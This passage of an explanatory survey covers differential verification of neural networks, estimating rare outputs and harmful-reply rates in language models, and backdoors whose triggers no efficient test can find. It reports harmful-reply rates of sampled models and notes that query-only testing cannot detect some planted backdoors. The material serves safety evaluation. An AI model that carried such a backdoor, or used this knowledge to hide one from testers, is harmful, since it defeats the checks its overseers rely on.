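Splitting the region at 0 makes the bound exact. For x between −1 and 0, every neuron is off and the difference is 0. For x between 0 and 1, every neuron is on, all the contributions are positive, and the same steps give [0, 0.41].

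Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built ReluDiff, a tool that works this way on pairs of networks with the same structure. If the bound is too loose, the tool tests some sample inputs for a counterexample, then splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. As a basic check, they compared a network with an identical copy. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs match, while ReluVal, a tool for single networks, timed out after several hours. The main tests used networks that steered aircraft away from collisions, read handwritten digits or recognised human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. The collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, have five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights.

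ReluDiff loses precision when a neuron could be either on or off, because it then replaces expressions in x with fixed numbers. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, used sloping bounds that keep some of the dependence on the inputs. They also gave certain hidden differences their own variables, so that errors could partly cancel in later layers. They illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two neurons, which they compare with its rounded copy:

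| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network alone | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and extra variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On a set of 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and could handle much larger input regions.

### Proving that two classifiers give the same label

A limit on the output difference does not settle whether two classifiers always agree. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore distinguish two properties:

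ε-equivalence: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

Top-1 equivalence: f and g predict the same label for every x in X

Both are coNP-complete to decide for ReLU networks. Teuber and colleagues proved this for Top-1 equivalence. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long on some networks.

Their tool, VeryDiff, represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Neurons share these variables, so the tool can track how their values move together. When checking ε-equivalence, its median speedup was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier.

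Tracking differences did not help with Top-1 equivalence. Even when two networks are very close, their labels can differ where one network's top two scores are nearly tied, and any region that crosses a boundary between labels contains such inputs. Teuber and colleagues proposed a property that is easier to achieve, which requires g to match f's label only where f is confident.

A little algebra shows why a bound on the difference is useful here. If f gives its top label a probability of at least c, its top score exceeds every other score by at least

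ln( c / (1 − c) )

For c = 0.9 this gap is 2.2. If no score differs between the networks by more than 1, the gap can shrink by at most 2, so the label cannot change. VeryDiff certified more than four times as many cases of this property as α,β-CROWN. The guarantee does not cover inputs on which f is unsure, and an attacker can choose those.

More recent work applies the same ideas to related problems. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a polynomial version of it that can process encrypted data. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also compares several runs of one network, and propagates bounds on the differences between matching neurons through the layers.

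A proof of ε-equivalence covers every input in X, including rare and adversarial ones. It therefore rules out any backdoor that changes the output by ε or more, provided the backdoor's trigger lies inside X. If X lets each pixel of a photo change by only three brightness levels, it excludes triggers such as a bright mark in the corner. Widening X makes the bounds looser and the calculation slower.

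These tools are far from able to handle language models. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 500,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, and its attention layers multiply activations by one another, which methods for plain ReLU networks do not support. The right choice of X is also unclear, since no small box around an ordinary prompt contains the jailbreaks testers care about.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

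Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the more modest problem of estimating how often a particular token t is the model's top choice for the next token when inputs come from a known distribution p. They studied tokens for which this probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

One approach is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which t comes up more often, and corrects for the change:

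P(t) = average over x from q of ( p(x) / q(x) ) · 1[ the model outputs t ]

Suppose t has a probability of one in a million under p, and q makes every input that produces t 100,000 times as likely. Then t appears in a tenth of the samples and each appearance counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is again one in a million. Wu and Hilton built q in two ways, both of which have to find inputs that produce t. One uses gradients to raise the probability of tokens that make t more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time.

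The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not. The tester records the activations just before the output for n ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the inputs, and combines every a with every b:

P(t) ≈ (number of pairs for which aᵢ + bⱼ would produce t) / n²

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The estimate is right only if a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

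Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination they chose 256 tokens and found the true probabilities by running the model on 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by combining activations. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between t's score and the highest score barely beat guessing the same number for every token.

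To measure accuracy, they used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in a real case.

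Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined this weakness in the same setting. For the rarest tokens, searches over inputs often found nothing and returned zero, while combining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method works through intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on, each closer to producing t:

P(t) = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(t | last level)

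Six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a million, and a tester can measure each one with few samples. This method did better than the combined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the combined activations could do better because they tended to overestimate, which a safety tester might well prefer.

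### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

These experiments used models that always choose the top token. Deployed models usually sample their replies, so a prompt they nearly always refuse can occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They generated one reply by always choosing the top token, then sampled 10,000 more.

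| Model | Requests with a harmful top-choice reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labelled the replies, so false alarms may inflate the last column. Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, with an unsafe copy of the model, steered away from refusals, as q. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

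Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the copy to make the event more common. They tested over 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

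A copy that makes only some versions of the event more common can miss the others and give an estimate that is far too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead. They pause at intervals, duplicate the partial replies that seem likely to lead to the event, and drop some of the others. They give each partial reply a weight and adjust it so that the estimate is correct on average.

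### Forecasting from a small sample to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompts will be among many more prompts than the developer has tested. They begin with each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

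and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line. If ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test sample and extend the line to larger n. If the line still fits there, the exponent of p shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in n. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

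The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each one, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions, forecasting the results for up to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful reply to n prompts, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), for up to 500,000 prompts. The table compares their average errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

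| Forecast | Straight line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so a minority of large misses must account for much of the average error. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

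Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were larger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the forecasting method outside language models.

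The forecasts assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing two models by their rare outputs

Suppose a tester has estimated the probability of the same rare behaviour for two models, P_f and P_g, on the same distribution of prompts. Two obvious comparisons are

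difference = P_f − P_g

log ratio = log₁₀( P_f / P_g )

The ratio is more informative for rare events. Probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ differ by only about 0.0001, but the log ratio is 3.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, compare models by their tail probabilities, though they do not present the result as a distance. They estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies to prompts from the same artificial distributions. For the ten open models, they also estimated the frequency of endless repetition on these prompts. The probabilities varied substantially both between models and between prompt distributions, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

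*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a sample of real traffic to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Its predictions were better than those from hard, specially selected prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, however, they beat the assumption of no change in only three of nine categories. Eshra and colleagues point out that such direct simulation also loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

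Using the log ratio as a functional distance is therefore an inference from this work, not an established method. It can miss differences between models, because two models can fail equally often on different prompts. Suppose each model always gives the same reply to a given prompt and fails on one prompt in a million. The log ratio is 0, but there may be up to two prompts in a million on which one model fails and the other doesn't. A tester could estimate how often this happens by applying importance sampling to a joint event, such as "g complies and f refuses". The event needs to be that specific because an estimate that counted every difference in wording would mostly measure those differences instead of the rare one.

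The result also depends heavily on the prompts. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply at 0.0002 for Qwen2.5 and 0.0000009 for Phi-4, a ratio of over 200. When the request was reworded, the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.19, a ratio of about 2.4. The smaller estimates are also uncertain. If two estimates can each be wrong by a factor of 16, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of about 250.

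### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Estimating a very small probability requires some guide to the event, such as a gradient, partial progress towards it or a smooth trend in the tail. A backdoor that responds only to an exact trigger may provide none of these. If the trigger consists of n unknown bits and the output is the same for every wrong guess, the tester may have to try all 2ⁿ possibilities, and will try about half of them on average. At a billion queries per second, finding a 40-bit trigger would take about nine minutes on average, and finding a 128-bit trigger would take about 5 × 10²¹ years. A trigger of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 78 bits.

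Real backdoors often leave clues that make the search easier, but an attacker can in principle prevent this. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor such that no efficient test using only queries will find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Differential verification uses the weights rather than only queries, but it is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

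Estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. If a similar argument worked for a backdoor, it could show that the backdoor exists without identifying the trigger. The probability would be a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who knows the trigger does not have to guess it.
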